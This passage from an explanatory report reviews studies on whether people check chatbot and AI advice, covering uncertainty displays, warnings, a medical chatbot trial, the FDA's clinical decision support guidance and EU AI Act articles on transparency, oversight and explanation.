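- Red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 82.0% | 47.2% | 34.8 |
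| One score | 76.8% | 56.3% | 20.5 |
| Diagram with scores | 81.6% | 50.6% | 31.0 |
| Highlighted words | 88.1% | 58.3% | 29.8 |

Someone who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would follow both equally often, so the last column is a rough measure of how well each group could tell. None of the displays increased it. (The variation between groups could be chance.)

Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4% for the plain answer, though one would expect a warning to reduce agreement. Perhaps the words without highlighting seemed more reliable by comparison. If so, that reassurance was unjustified, because a model can assign a high probability to a false statement.

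The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it reduced outside checking. Participants clicked a link for an estimated 31.8% of questions with it and 55.7% without it, and searched the web for 24.7% instead of 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have helped participants judge the answer without looking elsewhere. This is possible because their accuracy (64.6%) was close to that of the group with plain answers (65.7%). But they had replaced outside evidence with scores from the same model that wrote the answer, and such scores are often too high.

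The similar accuracy also suggests that the extra checking in the plain group achieved little. One participant reported verifying carefully and being very confident, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing. The questions were deliberately hard to answer with a search engine, so checking may work better for ordinary ones. But people would probably check less at home, without a search panel next to every answer.

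### Warnings and sources

Most studies do not show whether people checked the advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research relevant to the chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations offer to the public. They separate three things that researchers often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Their table marks all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining scepticism. If people rejected a wrong answer in the 12 studies not marked as examining verification, nobody knows whether they checked it or just disliked it.

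General warnings are the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt, but they have some of the weakest evidence. In one study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

More specific help seems to work better. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Cited sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think that sources make checking easier, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete. Sources have this advantage only when they support the claim, and they often don't.

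Judging by this evidence, a notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" would do little to help the woman on warfarin. She would at least know what to add if the notice warned her that the chatbot cannot account for medicines she hasn't mentioned.

Organisations cannot count on a warning to protect them either. Blanchard and colleagues describe how Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

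### Good models and confused conversations

In the cases so far, people were given an answer and had to decide whether to accept it. A chatbot's user also has to supply the context the answer is based on. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

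When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and significantly worse at naming relevant conditions.

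The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario, which suggests that participants had left out relevant details. About half of those relevant conditions did not appear in the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

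Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Real patients may do worse, because they have to work out which facts to include without the written case description that these users had.

The models made some of the mistakes themselves. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from a single reply that the advice was unstable. One participant did find a clever way to test the conditions the model suggested, by holding back a piece of information and later checking them against it.

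The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The more lasting result is that the models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with them. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly matched the humans' results. This is a problem for Fraile Navarro and colleagues' proposal to script a patient's replies, because a script may supply facts that a real person would never think to mention.

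### The FDA's test for clinical software

Regulators have started to write checking into their rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, software that helps health professionals to make decisions is exempt from device regulation if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
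2. It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends that developers state whom the software is for, which patients it covers and what information it uses. It also recommends that they describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, including any patient groups it has not been tested on. The output should identify anything unusual about the case, such as missing data. These recommendations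 apply even if the software is complex or proprietary, so an opaque model is not automatically excluded.

The guidance gives many examples, including these:

| Software | Exempt? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure, and shows how the patient's record matches the guidelines and what is missing from it | Yes, if it meets the other criteria | The professional can follow the match |
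| Lists options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs or the variables that mattered | No | The professional can't review the basis |
| Ranks depression treatments without providing the full studies or identifying those closest to the patient | No | The professional can't review the basis |
| Searches records for signs of sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm | No | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
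| Calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes | No | It advises a patient and the decision is urgent |

Software for urgent decisions fails the FDA's independent-review requirement because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. The FDA adds that time pressure increases automation bias, which means people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. The agency intends to regulate a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but it does not intend to enforce its device rules for one that predicts a patient's risk of future events of this kind from facts such as weight and blood pressure.

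Software that loses the exemption can still be sold, but the FDA's device rules apply to it, and it may need the agency's clearance or approval first. This seems sensible, because the regulator examines the software when its users cannot.

Software that advises patients or their carers cannot use the exemption, and the guidance classes it as a device. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of this software, under policies set out in other documents. How the FDA treats software also depends on what the developer intends it for. The guidance gives no example of a general-purpose chatbot, so it is unclear from the guidance how the FDA would treat the one the woman consulted about ibuprofen.

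### Does the FDA's test fit the evidence?

Parts of the guidance are well supported by the experimental findings. A professional who can see which guideline applies and how the patient's record matches it can verify the recommendation in Fok and Weld's sense. Identifying the studies whose participants most resemble the patient also helps with the reference class problem. The FDA warns developers against information overload and tells them to put the most important facts first.

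Other parts are weaker. A list of the variables that influenced a recommendation is the kind of explanation that rarely helped people in the studies Fok and Weld collected. A general description of the algorithm may help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, but a doctor cannot use it to tell whether a particular recommendation is right.

The larger problem is that the test covers whether the software is *intended* to enable review, with little about whether reviews happen. The guidance says developers may need to test usability "in some cases". It also assumes that professionals using non-urgent software will have enough time to review the advice, but a doctor with many patients may not spend 8 minutes checking advice that took 1 minute to read.

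Professional knowledge does not guarantee that people will rely on AI advice appropriately. Doctors know far more than the participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study, so they should catch more mistakes. But in a study cited by Bean and colleagues, doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### Three articles of the EU's AI Act

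The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to checking a system's advice.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known circumstances could affect its accuracy. They must also give its performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and information for interpreting the output "where applicable", so people could disagree about when either is required.

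The next article, *Article 14* on the European Commission's site, requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of "automation bias". For some systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

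The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a separate right to an explanation for people subject to an organisation's decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the person considers its legal or similarly significant effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

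The first two of these duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page lists 2 August 2026 as that article's starting date. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

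### Would these duties lead to checking?

Article 13 comes closest to what has worked in experiments. If a hospital learns from the instructions that a system performs poorly for people on blood thinners, its staff know which recommendations to check. But this helps only if the information reaches the person who reads the advice, and the article only requires that it be given to the deployer, in this case the hospital.

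Making people aware of automation bias is less promising, because it resembles the general warnings that did little in the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it also cause the bias. For example, a provider can mention the bias in its training materials, but the hospital decides how many recommendations each pharmacist must review per hour. Being able to override a system also helps people little if they cannot tell when they should.

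The right to an explanation comes too late to prevent a mistake, but it may help someone correct one. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and explains that low income was a main element. The applicant can't verify the system's prediction, but can see if the bank has the wrong income. They couldn't spot that error if the bank cited only "financial circumstances".

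The Act's transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* page. The duties require organisations to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but this doesn't help people judge a particular answer.

The three articles offer little to someone who consults a chatbot about her own back. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the instructions and oversight duties are not designed for users like her. She also makes the decision herself, so she has no organisation to demand an explanation from under Article 86.

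Neither the FDA's guidance nor these three articles expressly requires a developer to measure how often users catch its system's mistakes. A hospital could run a fairly simple test by mixing wrong recommendations with right ones for invented patients and counting how often its pharmacists follow each kind. About 100 judgements of wrong recommendations, from different pharmacists, would be enough to estimate the share that pharmacists reject, to within 10 percentage points. Some of the wrong recommendations should suit most patients but not the one described, such as ibuprofen for a woman whose record lists warfarin on the second page.
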